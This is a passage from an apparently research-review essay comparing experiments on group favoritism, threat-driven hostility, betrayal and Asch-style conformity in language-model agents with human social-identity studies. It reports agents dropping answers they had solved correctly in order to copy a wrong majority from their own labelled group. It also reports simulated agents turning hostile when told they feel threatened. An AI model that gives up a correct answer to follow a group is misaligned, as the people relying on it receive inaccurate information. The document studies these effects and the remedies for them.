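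An agent therefore needs either a familiar name or a team label to connect a candidate with the record. This corrects a possible misreading of the earlier result, but it has little bearing on group identity, because even a devoted football fan would treat two people alike if nothing revealed which club either supported.

### Scripted histories

In a more informative test, Chen replaced the log of real play with six invented logs, each covering ten rounds. The agents then made the same decision. They could keep points, and the labels were hidden but the names were familiar. The table shows the in-group candidate's lead in points, which is negative where the outsider got more.

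| What the log contained | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarized: each group favored itself | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Egalitarian: everyone split evenly | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reversed: the agent's group favored the other group | −5.0 | −9.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Polarized, but this teammate was stingy to the agent and this outsider generous | 4.3 | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.0 |
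| Polarized, showing only the agent's own choices | 5.1 | 6.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Polarized, showing only other agents' choices | 4.2 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favored the outsider after reading the reversed history. Greater generosity can't explain this, because it can enlarge a lead but not reverse it. The result also suggests that any built-in preference for one's own side is small. Such a preference should make the polarized lead larger than the reversed one, and half the difference between them gives a rough estimate of its size. That estimate is about half a point on GPT-4.1 mini, almost nothing on Terra, and below 0.7 on every OpenAI model.

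When a candidate's own record conflicted with the group pattern, eleven models relied on the individual record and gave more to the generous outsider. The four smallest still favored the stingy teammate. Some models in between were easily swayed. GPT-4o, for example, favored the outsider by 1.3 points when the labels were hidden but the teammate by 1.4 when they were shown.

Astra followed a polarized history about as closely as GPT-4.1 mini did, although it had earlier seemed indifferent to groups. In live play it had opened with an even split, so the log it later read contained only even splits. Whether a population of Astra agents develops favoritism may therefore depend on its first few moves. Most of the other OpenAI models start with some favoritism because of the label. This favoritism enters the log, which then strengthens it, so part of the history effect in live play comes indirectly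 from the label.

Copying explains Claude Opus 5.5's behavior less well. It followed the reversed history and rewarded the generous outsider, but it barely favored its own group when everyone else in the log favored theirs. Chen concludes that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favor its own group. No OpenAI model behaved this way. Most of the models came from OpenAI, and Chen did not run the most capable Claude model, so nobody knows how common the exception is.

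### What the copying consists of

Chen concludes from these results that agents do what they have watched their group do. They treat strangers this way based on the group label, but not individuals whose record they can track. The scripted histories support the claim that the log drives the behavior, but give weaker support for calling it "conformity" to the group.

In live play, an agent sees little of how its group behaves, because the program adds each split only to the logs of the agents that took part. In each round, an agent takes part once as a giver and about twice as a recipient. A3 therefore learns its team's customs mostly from what its teammates gave it. Repaying them would produce a history effect even if A3 had no notion of a norm. Repayment would also explain why most models prefer a generous outsider to a stingy teammate.

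However, repayment can't be the whole explanation. Terra led by 6.3 points when the log showed only its own past choices, so it had nobody to repay. Agents commonly repeat themselves. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that queried health records, planned a car's path or classified network attacks, none of which involved groups. The more closely a new task resembled one in memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The agents also copied their old mistakes. On health records, an agent that stored all its work got 13% of tasks right, compared with 39% for one that stored only correct work.

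GPT-4.1 mini responded slightly more to its own past choices than to those of others, so for that model, much of what Chen calls conformity to the group may be consistency with itself. Astra provides the best evidence for Chen's reading, because it ignored its own supposed favoritism almost completely and followed everyone else's.

Neither of the simpler explanations easily accounts for the newcomers, because the agent had never given them anything or received anything from them. The agent could still expect a Blue newcomer to behave as other Blue agents had, much as Yamagishi thought people expect favors from their own group. It might also treat any feature a newcomer shares with agents it knows as a guide to the newcomer's behavior. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026), models read about meetings in which colleagues repeatedly backed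 a speaker in a green shirt. The models then heard from a new speaker and voted on whether to display an apple or a banana. Three of six models followed the new speaker more often if the shirt was green than if it was yellow, one did the opposite, and two never followed the speaker in either color. The prompt gave the voter no shirt color, so the models that followed green were not favoring a member of their own group. The evidence is thin, but agents could extend a team's reputation to strangers with the same label in a similar way.

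### Whether following a norm rules out identity

In the human theories, conformity and group identity go together, whereas Chen presents conformity as an alternative to "an acquired identity". Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), in *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, explain that in social identity theory people first place themselves in a group and then adopt its norms. Those norms can change quickly when their group changes. A loyal member of a group that favors outsiders should therefore favor outsiders too. The reversed histories are evidence against a fixed urge to favor one's own group, but they are compatible with group identity as these psychologists understand it.

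People in minimal groups also follow norms. In an experiment in Jetten's *Intergroup Norms and Intergroup Discrimination* (1996), people's allocations matched their own group's norm of fairness or discrimination. In *A normative perspective of discrimination in the minimal group paradigm* (2023), Iacoviello, Kulich and Spears told 410 people in the United States either that members of their new group thought they should favor one another or that they should not. About 33% of those told that members should favor one another chose the discriminatory option, compared with 17% of those told they should not.

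Iacoviello and colleagues argue that people in minimal groups discriminate because they assume their fellow members expect it. In a related experiment, participants discriminated more when they imagined being watched by their own group than by social scientists. Agents without a log may be making a similar assumption. They know only their team's name, so they have to guess how the team behaves, and that guess could produce the small label effect. A log replaces the guess with evidence. The parallel is loose, because the people learned what their group approved of and the agents saw only what others had done.

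Identity would explain favoritism better than copying does if agents that identified more strongly with their group also followed its norms more closely. *Strength of identification and intergroup differentiation* (Jetten, Spears and Manstead, 1997) tested for this link in 191 psychology students in Amsterdam. A questionnaire was used to make some students feel more attached to their subject than others. Some students were then told that psychology students cared mainly about their own benefits. Of the students told this, the more attached gave psychology 46.6% of the space in a university newspaper, and the less attached gave it 40.0%. When the norm was fairness, attachment made no significant difference. The study supports the identity explanation only modestly, because the effect wasn't significant when the students divided money, and the questionnaire changed their attachment only slightly.

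An experimenter could run the same test on agents by first varying how strongly they identify with the group and then showing them the log. An agent that merely continues a pattern should follow the log equally closely however strongly it identifies. It is hard, though, to make an agent identify more strongly without also hinting that it should be loyal. Chen's identification ratings don't solve this problem, because the agents gave them after playing.

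Another useful test would give the two groups different norms. In A3's log, Blue agents could split evenly while Gold agents favor Gold. A3 should split evenly if it sees itself as Blue, but Gold's behavior should also influence it if it copies whatever is common in the log. None of Chen's six scripts has this combination. Soffer and colleagues found that models adopt in-group answers more readily than out-group ones, which suggests that A3's response would depend on which group the behavior came from.

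Even people don't always behave as self-categorization theory predicts. Pryor, Perfors and Howe (2019), in *Conformity to the descriptive norms*, asked Americans whether they would report a bank robber who had given the money to an orphanage. All of them learned what most people on their side of an issue such as gun control had chosen, and some also learned that 85% of the other side had chosen the opposite. The theory predicts that this extra information would push them further toward their own side's choice, but it drew them toward their opponents'. An agent that copied both teams would therefore be departing from the theory much as people with real political loyalties do.

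## Scarcity, threat, betrayal and leaving the group

Psychologists have predictions about how people respond when their group runs short of resources, comes under attack, turns on its own members or loses members to a rival. An agent with a group identity should respond in broadly similar ways, while one that mainly copies what it has seen might not.

### Scarcity and competition

Realistic conflict theory holds that competition makes groups hostile, and the best-known evidence for this comes from a summer camp. In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team took 22 boys, aged about eleven, to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They kept two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, apart until each had its own name, flag and habits. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes the tournament that followed. The winning group would get a trophy,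 and each of its members a medal and a four-bladed knife. After losing on the first day, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag the next morning, and staff had to stop the fighting.

Solidarity within each group peaked at the same time as hostility between the groups. Shared meals and films didn't help, and the boys used them to trade more insults. The hostility faded only after a series of tasks that both groups cared about and neither could manage alone.

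By their own account, however, the staff adjusted scores to keep the contest close and arranged for the Eagles to win, because they feared a defeat would break up the smaller group. Perry's *The view from the boys* (2014) adds that staff supplied the matches for flag burning, whereas Sherif's team wrote that a boy found them. At an earlier camp in 1953, staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. The boys suspected an experiment, and one found a staff notebook that confirmed it. Michael Billig, Tajfel's former collaborator, argued that the experimenters were a third group in the camps. The Dublin Review of Books' *Them and Us* (2018) concludes that the study now looks manipulated, but that this doesn't make the theory wrong.

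To test the theory that scarcity increases bias, Lee limited how often agents could be generous. An agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns, and the program changed any further attempt to a neutral action. The gap between agents' trust in their own group and their trust in the other group shrank on all six models, although the theory predicts that it should grow.

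| Model | Trust bias without the budget | Trust bias with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

These results provide little evidence for or against Sherif's theory, because each agent had its own budget and neither group could win anything at the other's expense. Lee acknowledges that the design lacks the original study's competition for prizes.

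The budget also lowered bias for reasons unrelated to group relations. OLMo 2 had cooperated on 68% of its turns, so the limit removed most of the actions through which it could discriminate. Llama 3.1 almost never cooperated or offered alliances, so the limit hardly restricted it. But its agents gave more compliments once their prompts mentioned a budget, on about 93% of turns instead of 85%, which left less room to treat the groups differently.

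Falcon 3 came closest to the prediction. With the budget, it offered alliances on 10.4% of its turns with in-group members and 1.7% of its turns with outsiders, a wider gap than without the budget. Trust among its agents also clustered more by group, while trust among Qwen3 agents clustered less.

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had six agents in two teams of three play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 5. In one tournament, every agent played every other agent for a personal score. In another, agents played only the opposing team, and the team with the higher total won. In a third, agents played matches within and between teams and were prompted with both goals.

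Two of the three models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, cooperated most in the combined tournament, including in the opening round of each match, when the prompt hid the opponent's name and team. The third, Cogito, cooperated more than the other two overall, especially when it faced only the opposing team. Tonini and Galke suspect that it understood the game less well.

The result resembles the solidarity at Robbers Cave, but the instructions could have produced it without any attachment to a team. Cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's total, from 5 to 6 if the teammate also cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the teammate defects. In the combined tournament, two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates. An agent trying to maximize the team score would therefore have some reason to cooperate with a stranger.

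Other studies of pressure among agents have had mixed results. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes one by Ma and colleagues, in which competition for survival made debating agents too combative and worse at their task, and one by Dai and colleagues, in which survival pressure led to more cooperative social structures. Neither study isolates the effect of competition on favoritism between groups. Nobody has yet given two teams of agents a prize that only one can win and compared their favoritism with that of identical teams without a prize.

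### Threats from another group

Integrated threat theory concerns what people believe about another group, whether or not the belief is true. It separates realistic threats, to safety or resources, from symbolic threats, to values and traditions. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, tested both on 25 agents in a simulated town. The agents had jobs and personalities, and the researchers randomly assigned them to Group A or Group B. For three simulated days the agents planned, moved around and talked, while the program kept adding statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" to each agent's perceptions and memory. In the conditions without a threat, it added statements that the agent did not feel threatened.

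The researchers ran the town ten times in each of four conditions and had another language model label hostile actions toward the other group. If the statistical model codes each threat as simply present or absent, its coefficients imply these rates:

| Threat in the agents' prompts | Hostile actions relative to no threat |
|---|---|
| Symbolic only | 17% more |
| Realistic only | 39% more |
| Both | 40% more |

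Symbolic threat added almost nothing to hostility once agents also faced a realistic threat, meaning they believed that their safety or resources were at risk. Symbolic threat did make agents favor their own group more on questionnaires, and this bias accounted for nearly all of its effect on hostility. Realistic threat also increased hostility directly.

Hostile acts became less frequent after friendly contact between the groups, whereas contact alone had not reduced hostility at Robbers Cave. But the researchers didn't assign contact at random, so agents in a calmer situation may have had both more contact and fewer fights. In another 160 runs, some with groups of unequal size, hostility came mainly from the majority, although no agent had been told the group sizes. That pattern was clear for whole towns but not statistically significant for individual agents.

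This is a fair test of whether believing in a threat leads to hostility, but not of whether competition creates that belief, because the town didn't need to contain a real threat. An agent told repeatedly that it feels threatened may also write hostile actions because they fit the character it is playing.

Abdurahman and colleagues found patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguished threatening passages from harmless ones. When they added the threat patterns to the model's activity in new scenarios that contained no threat, its responses became modestly more hostile. The link between threat and hostility therefore doesn't depend only on the wording of the prompt, though the model could still have learned it from stories in its training data. The link may also be specific to certain models. The researchers chose a Mistral model with relatively few restrictions because GPT-4o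 and Claude 3.7 had either shown no hostility or refused to take part.

Chen gave agents a log of an attack instead of telling them how they felt. After ten rounds of ordinary play, the log described five more in which the other team excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's team. Favoritism showed no general change across the fifteen OpenAI models, though it should have risen if outside conflict strengthens solidarity. It rose by 2.4 points out of ten on GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 on GPT-5.1. Several models already gave everything to their own side after ordinary play, so their favoritism couldn't rise further, but that doesn't explain the drop on GPT-5.1.

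GPT-6 Astra, which normally divides points evenly, reported identifying with its group 4.5 points more strongly after the attack, on a scale from −6 to +6. It also treated familiar teammates better, but it gave newcomers with its own label no preference, however severe the attack. Chen interprets this as a reaction against the attackers and not as attachment to the group, since people who rally to their country in wartime would normally also favor compatriots they had never met.

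### Betrayal and repair

In another version of the log, two named teammates persecuted the agent and the rest of its team accepted it. The agent's stated identification fell by 3 to 9 points and became negative on every OpenAI model. Between 58% and 100% of agents, depending on the model, said they would leave. Agents that only watched a teammate being persecuted lost about half as much identification as the victim.

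In twelve models, victims also gave far less to teammates other than the two persecutors. They mostly kept 8 or 9 of their ten points rather than giving them to the other team. The smallest models kept giving to the group they said they wanted to leave, which is a good reason to measure an agent's choices as well as its stated feelings. Three neutral rounds didn't restore identification with the group in any model.

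Chen then tried three kinds of repair: the persecutors apologized, they returned the points, or the rest of the team publicly reprimanded them. The table shows the victim's identification with its team fifteen rounds after the persecution ended.

| Model | Nothing done | Apology | Points returned | Public reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
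| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 | +1.0 | +2.5 | +3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

A reprimand from teammates worked best on fourteen of the fifteen models. Behavior on Terra followed the same order. Favoritism toward the team was 9.3 points when teammates reprimanded the persecutors, 6.9 when the persecutors returned the points, 6.1 when they apologized and 2.3 when nobody did anything. On the stronger models, victims still gave the persecutors almost nothing, regardless of what had happened since.

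Chen argues that norm-following predicts this, because a reprimand tells the agent how its group thinks members should behave. A simpler possibility is that the victim judged each teammate separately. It had reason to punish the other teammates for going along with the persecution, and they made up for it by reprimanding the persecutors. Offering the victim a choice involving a newcomer to its team, who took no part in either event, would help separate these explanations.

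### Saying one thing and paying for another

When there are only two teams, an agent whose team is under attack can leave only by joining the attackers. Almost no agents said they would. Chen then added a neutral third team and asked again. About 90% of GPT-4.1 mini agents said they would leave, as did 23–30% of GPT-4o agents. No agents on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Sol, Astra or o3 said they would.

The agents could then leave their team by giving up three of their ten points. All of them left on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Astra. Between 30% and 72% left on the main GPT-5 models, o3 and o4-mini, including on some models where no agent had said it would leave. Of those that left, 82–100% joined the neutral team. Agents persecuted by their own team gave up the points to leave even more often, at rates of 92–100% on fourteen models.

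The option to leave doesn't by itself explain these departures, since on thirteen models no agents paid to leave when nobody had attacked them. Chen describes the gap between what agents said and what they did as "Words say loyal; feet leave," but an agent can pay to escape an attack without being disloyal, just as a refugee can leave a country and remain attached to it. The result shows that an agent's stated intention to stay poorly predicts what it will do, and that most of these agents would not accept continued losses for their group when they could go elsewhere.

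### A member's success or disgrace

People take pride when fellow group members succeed and distance themselves when they fail. Chen draws this prediction from football studies that Robert Cialdini and colleagues published in 1976 and from work by C. R. Snyder and colleagues in 1986. To test it, Chen added news to the agents' logs that one teammate had won a tournament, become rich, lost everything or been caught cheating.

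A teammate's success raised pride in eight of the fifteen models and identification in six. Some of the others were already at the top of both scales. Astra responded most clearly, with 79% of its agents giving up a point to display the team's badge, compared with none before. A teammate's cheating had a more consistent effect, lowering pride in all fifteen models. In fourteen of them, 96–100% of agents gave up a point to publicly disavow the cheat. Among the Claude models, every Haiku 4.5 agent gave up the point, compared with 12% of Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Opus 5.5 agents.

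Before the scandal, 98% of GPT-5.4 agents paid to show the badge, and 48% did afterward. Paying for the badge is a small sacrifice, but Chen offered it as an explicit option, so an agent could have chosen it because a proud team member in a story would.

The scandal hardly affected how agents treated their other teammates, with favoritism changing by less than one point on fourteen models. The team's reaction did affect how agents treated the cheater. When teammates condemned the cheating, the stronger models paid less often to disavow the cheater themselves. When teammates excused it, the share that paid fell to 44% on GPT-4.1 and 8% on o3, even though identification with the team dropped further on most models. Agents thus followed their teammates' view of the cheating while reporting less attachment to the team, which fits copying better than loyalty.

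Chen predicted that a tournament winner sharing the prize would make the team look more generous and so increase giving to other teammates, but giving did not increase. Chen suggests that one act changes an individual's reputation, but establishing a norm takes repeated behavior. This explanation is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

People also sometimes judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing. José Marques and colleagues named this the "black sheep effect" in 1988. Chen found no sign of it. Several smaller models and o3 treated a cheat from their own team more leniently than one from the other team, by 1 to 4.3 points. The test is weak for models that gave the cheating teammate nothing, because they couldn't have gone lower. Chen also measured how many points the offender got, while the human effect concerns how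 people judge the offender.

### An open door to a richer group

Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory predicts that people in a low-status group will try to move to a higher-status one if they can. Chen gave three teams very different amounts of wealth, showed each agent's wealth beside its name, and let every agent change teams for free after ten rounds. Out of 2,304 offers, agents on eight models accepted none, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%. Members of the poorest team moved no more than 8% of the time. They usually explained that their teammates had treated them well.

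A poor agent had little reason to switch teams, though. It would still have only its own wealth, and it would lose teammates who had been giving it points. On eleven models, the poorest team had gained more during play than the richest. A better test of the theory would let newcomers share the richer team's wealth or status.

Many agents did move when the richer team invited them. All agents accepted on GPT-4o mini and 93% on GPT-4o, but at most 3% did on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Terra and several other strong models, and at most 2% on the Claude models. Chen says the agents that moved were responding to "being wanted". But an invitation in a prompt is also a suggestion, and weaker models may simply be more likely to follow it.

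Chen then gave every agent a log in which it had changed teams, regardless of what it had chosen. When dividing points between two strangers, one from the old team and one from the new, agents on fourteen models favored the one with the new team's label. On Terra, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, 79–89% still said they preferred the old team. It is hard to call this stated attachment a group identity, except in the weakest sense, when the agent favors strangers from another group.

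Five models, including Astra and o3, kept rewarding former teammates who had been good to them but treated strangers from the same team as outsiders. No model punished deserters, but agents running on most strong models gave an established teammate about nine points and a newcomer about one.

The agents' responses match some human patterns much better than others.

| Pattern in people | Do agents show it? |
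|---|---|
| Competition for a prize increases bias | Untested; a limit on generous acts lowered bias |
| Belief in a threat increases hostility | Yes, on one Mistral model |
| Outside attack strengthens solidarity | Not in general; some models rallied and others did the reverse |
| Betrayal weakens identification | Yes, on every model tested |
| A member's success brings pride | On about half the models |
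| A member's disgrace brings shame | Yes, though some models would not pay to disavow the member |
| Bad members get harsher treatment than bad outsiders | No; some models were more lenient |
| Members of poor groups move to richer ones | Rarely, unless invited, and then mostly on weaker models |

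## Whose answers agents believe

If an agent can answer a physics question correctly alone but drops that answer because its own group disagrees, group bias has made it less accurate. The mistake can then spread to every agent that reads its reply. By contrast, an agent that favors its own team when dividing ten points between two strangers makes no factual error, because no division is correct.

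### Wrong majorities among people

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room worked for Asch, and on some trials they all named the same wrong line before the real participant spoke. Participants repeated the wrong answer on about 32% of those trials. When just one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that accounts of the study emphasize the 75% of participants who gave in at least once, although about 68% of answers were independent.

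Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. Rewarding correct answers with money lowered it only to 25%.

*Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) tested whether conformity depends on who makes up the majority. Fifty psychology students judged lines alongside three helpers, whom the experimenters introduced as students of either psychology or ancient history. When everyone answered aloud, participants adopted the helpers' wrong answer on 58% of trials if the helpers were introduced as psychology students and on 8% if they were introduced as ancient history students.

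Soffer and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline of 32% for a majority without a group label. But Knowt's *Abrams et al. (1990)*, a set of student notes, gives 32% as the average over the study's four conditions, all of which had a group label. Asch's participants, who also conformed 32% of the time, provide a better baseline.

In the other two conditions, participants wrote their answers privately. The in-group then had less influence and the out-group more, and according to Knowt the difference between them was no longer significant. Group membership therefore mainly affected what participants said in front of others. It may also have affected what they believed, since they reported more uncertainty when the in-group disagreed with them than when the out-group did.

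The gap between 58% and 8% is also unusually large. In *Peer influence* (Stallen, Smidts and Sanfey, 2013), 24 people judged numbers of dots after seeing someone else's estimate. They matched an in-group member's estimate on 67.8% of trials and an out-group member's on 65.4%.

### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Soffer and colleagues adapted Asch's experiment for twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included lines drawn in text characters, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it got the same question again in a new call, which listed the answers of seven peers. The peers were scripted, and all seven gave the same wrong letter. The measure was:

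*conformity rate = trials on which the model adopts the majority's wrong answer ÷ trials on questions it had solved alone*

When the peers had no group labels, the rate was 13.3%. In the minimal-group version, the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue and labeled each peer Blue or Green. In another version, the prompt stated the model's real family, such as Llama, and labeled the peers as members of that family or as GPT models.

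| Groups | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average, including a version with AI and human peers | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The in-group increase is small and depends on which models are included. The increase for model families was not statistically significant, largely because of Llama-3.2-3B. That model copied 40.8% of wrong answers from unlabeled peers, while no other model exceeded 16.9%, and it conformed less whenever the peers had labels. Without that model, the increase for model families was 4.4 points and clearly significant.

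Comparing the two labels with each other gives a firmer result than comparing either with the unlabeled prompt, which also lacks the sentence about groups. Blue and Green majorities differ only in their label, and the model followed Blue ones 12.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0). Swapping the colors changed the rates by less than one point.

If the unlabeled rate is a neutral baseline, most of this gap comes from distrust of outsiders. The Green label cut conformity by about two thirds, while the Blue label raised it by only about a quarter. Lee's agents, by contrast, discriminated mainly by being extra kind to their own group.

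These models are fairly small and no longer recent. On eight of the tasks, the two smallest models followed an unlabeled majority 27.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for those with at least 27 billion parameters. A more capable model reliably solves more of the questions, so a label can influence fewer of its answers.

### When one peer is right

Soffer and colleagues then had one of the seven peers give the correct answer. Without labels, this ally made little difference to average conformity, which was 14.1% with the ally and 13.3% without. The larger models conformed slightly less, but five of the twelve models conformed more. Small and medium models mostly abandoned the wrong answer only when the correct peers were close to a majority.

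With labels, the effect of the ally depended on its group:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A correct ally from the majority's own group changed little, but one from the opposite group amplified the existing effect of the majority's label. For example, a Blue model was more likely to copy a wrong answer from six Blue peers when one Green peer answered correctly than when seven Blue peers all gave the wrong answer. In Asch's experiments, by contrast, any correct ally helped participants resist the majority.

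One possible reason is contrast. Nothing draws attention to the label when all seven peers share it, but a single Green entry among six Blue ones stands out and links the correct answer to the other group. Soffer and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

### Similar and dissimilar personas

*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used personas instead of group labels. Each agent received a short description of a person, such as a software engineer who values logical reasoning. A language model wrote six variations on that description, from "completely unrelated" (similarity 0) to "almost same" (similarity 1). Agents with a similarity of 0.6 or more counted as in-group peers, and those with 0.4 or less as out-group peers.

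The agent answered a question alone, then saw one peer of each kind give a different answer. In the main test both peers were wrong. The Tribe Coefficient measures which one the agent followed, using only questions it had answered correctly alone:

*Tribe Coefficient = rate of adopting the similar peer's wrong answer − rate of adopting the dissimilar peer's wrong answer*

Suppose the software engineer answers 100 questions correctly on its own, then sees a data scientist and an artist each give a different wrong answer to every question. If it switches to the data scientist's answer 30 times and the artist's 12 times, the coefficient is 18 points. A coefficient of zero means similarity made no difference, even if the agent often switched to its peers' wrong answers.

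The table shows the coefficient on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The similarity gap is the similar peer's score minus the dissimilar peer's.

| Similarity gap | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 5.1 | 1.8 | −2.7 |
| 0.6 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 16.1 |
| 0.8 | 17.6 | 16.0 | 28.9 |
| 1.0 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 35.5 |

The coefficient generally grew with the gap on other question sets too, and reached 48.5 points for Qwen3-8B on a set of reasoning problems.

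Similarity had less influence when the agent saw only one peer. GPT-4o adopted 38.3% of wrong answers on MMLU-Pro from a similar peer and 30.8% from a dissimilar one. Across six question sets and three models, this difference ranged from 2.0 to 11.6 percentage points, so most of a lone peer's influence did not depend on its persona. Similarity matters more when two peers give competing answers, probably because an agent that doubts its own answer has no other way to choose between theirs.

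Similarity also affected how much agents benefited from a correct peer. At the largest gap, GPT-4o got 52.8% of questions right when both peers were wrong. A correct dissimilar peer raised this to 58.0%, and a correct similar peer raised it to 87.0%. DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing from the dissimilar peer. Qwen3-8B gained almost 22 points from the dissimilar peer and 58 from the similar one.

Unlike the Blue and Green labels, though, a persona gives an agent a personality to act out. These agents may just have been acting in character, like the pupils in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

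### What reduces the bias

Asking models to reason step by step before answering roughly halved their conformity to an unlabeled majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%. With reasoning, they conformed to an in-group majority 8.1% of the time and to an out-group majority 5.6% of the time. Reasoning removed about three quarters of the gap between these two rates, which shrank from 9.1 points to 2.4. For Blue and Green, the gap shrank from 12.2 points to 3.2. The two rates still differ significantly from each other, but Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralizes both group effects because neither rate differs significantly from the 6.7% for an unlabeled majority.

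Reasoning also stopped an out-group ally from increasing conformity to an in-group majority, except for a small effect when the groups were Blue and Green. But reasoning takes more computation, which operators often limit to save money. Soffer and colleagues also cite research in which reasoning made models less willing to accept a majority's correct answer.

Lei and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-4o. The simplest, an instruction to judge each answer by its factual correctness and ignore any similarity to the peer, lowered the Tribe Coefficient the most. Having the agent argue for and against each answer came second, and having it imagine the views of a logician and a skeptic came third. Since a one-sentence instruction can reduce the bias, the bias can't be very deeply rooted, but developers will add the instruction only if they already suspect the problem.

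Removing the peers' persona descriptions brought the coefficient close to zero on all three models. Lei and colleagues take this as confirmation that identity causes the bias. The result does rule out a hidden difference between the peers' answers as the cause. But removing the descriptions would end the preference whatever the agent's reason for relying on them, even if it had used them to judge expertise. The same limitation applied when Chen hid both names and labels.

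Soffer and colleagues also propose that every agent commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's. Peer labels then could not affect the first answers, and those answers would remain independent, which matters because an agent that copies the majority adds a vote without adding evidence.

### Good judgment or group bias?

An agent can trust some sources more than others without being biased. If a source answers four-option questions correctly 70% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, it gives the correct answer seven times as often as any particular wrong one (70% against 10%). Its answer should therefore multiply the odds of that option over any other by seven. A source that guesses is right 25% of the time, and its answer shouldn't change the odds. If a source is right less often than that, its answer is evidence against the option it picks.

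By this standard, the Blue and Green labels should have no effect, because the prompt gives no reason to think that either group knows more. An agent might still assume that its own group is more reliable. *Social Influence and Group Identity* (Spears, 2021) describes something similar in people. In self-categorization theory, people who are unsure rely on in-group members for information because they expect those members to see the world as they do. Their trust is then both sincere and a product of identity, so evidence that an agent treats its group as better informed would not rule out a group identity.

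The ally results are harder to explain as sensible weighting. The models' conformity rose by 4.6 points when they had a correct out-group ally. If they gave outsiders' answers no weight, they would have ignored the ally, and conformity would have stayed the same or fallen slightly, since only six peers were now giving the wrong answer. The rise would make sense if the models thought outsiders did worse than guessing, but then they should hardly ever have copied a wrong out-group majority, and they did so on 7.6% of trials.

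Another experiment by Soffer and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of a source's quality from the effect of its group membership. The researchers labeled peers as having or lacking a safety credential, such as an audit, and varied what they told the model about its own status. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer.

| The model's own status | Majority with the credential | Majority without it |
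|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Not stated | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The credential had a larger effect than shared membership, although a safety audit is little evidence of whether a system can answer a chemistry question. When the majority lacked the credential, models that also lacked it followed the majority about four times as often as models that had it, even though the peers were described in the same way. This is good evidence that a shared label affects what agents believe, beyond how good the source seems. However, an agent could be reasoning from its own case that if it can solve the problem without the credential, perhaps others can too.

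Lei and colleagues' experiments are less able to separate the effects of similarity and expertise. Across 57 exam subjects, the Tribe Coefficient was higher where GPT-4o was less accurate (r = −0.70), which they interpret as agents falling back on identity when a task gets hard. But a sensible agent would also rely more on others when it was unsure, and the coefficient can't be large where an agent rarely changes its answer. Testing whether an artist agent trusts another artist more than a physicist on a physics question would separate similarity from expertise.

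The agents in both studies also had no record of how often each peer had been right. If a Blue agent knew that Green peers had answered nine of the last ten questions correctly and Blue peers only five, continuing to follow Blue would be a bias. Soffer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Joseph Marks and others in which people showed this kind of bias, discounting out-group judgments even on tasks where the out-group was more accurate.

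## Whom agents team up with, with and without labels

When agents choose their own contacts, a mild preference for others like themselves can divide the population. If Blue agents mostly message other Blue agents, they hear mostly Blue opinions, and the population may split into clusters that seldom agree. Network researchers call it homophily when agents direct more contact, trust or agreement to those who share their label or traits. A faction is a cluster whose boundary follows a group label. Homophily doesn't always produce factions, since agents can slightly prefer their own kind and still deal with everyone.

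### Factions in mixed teams

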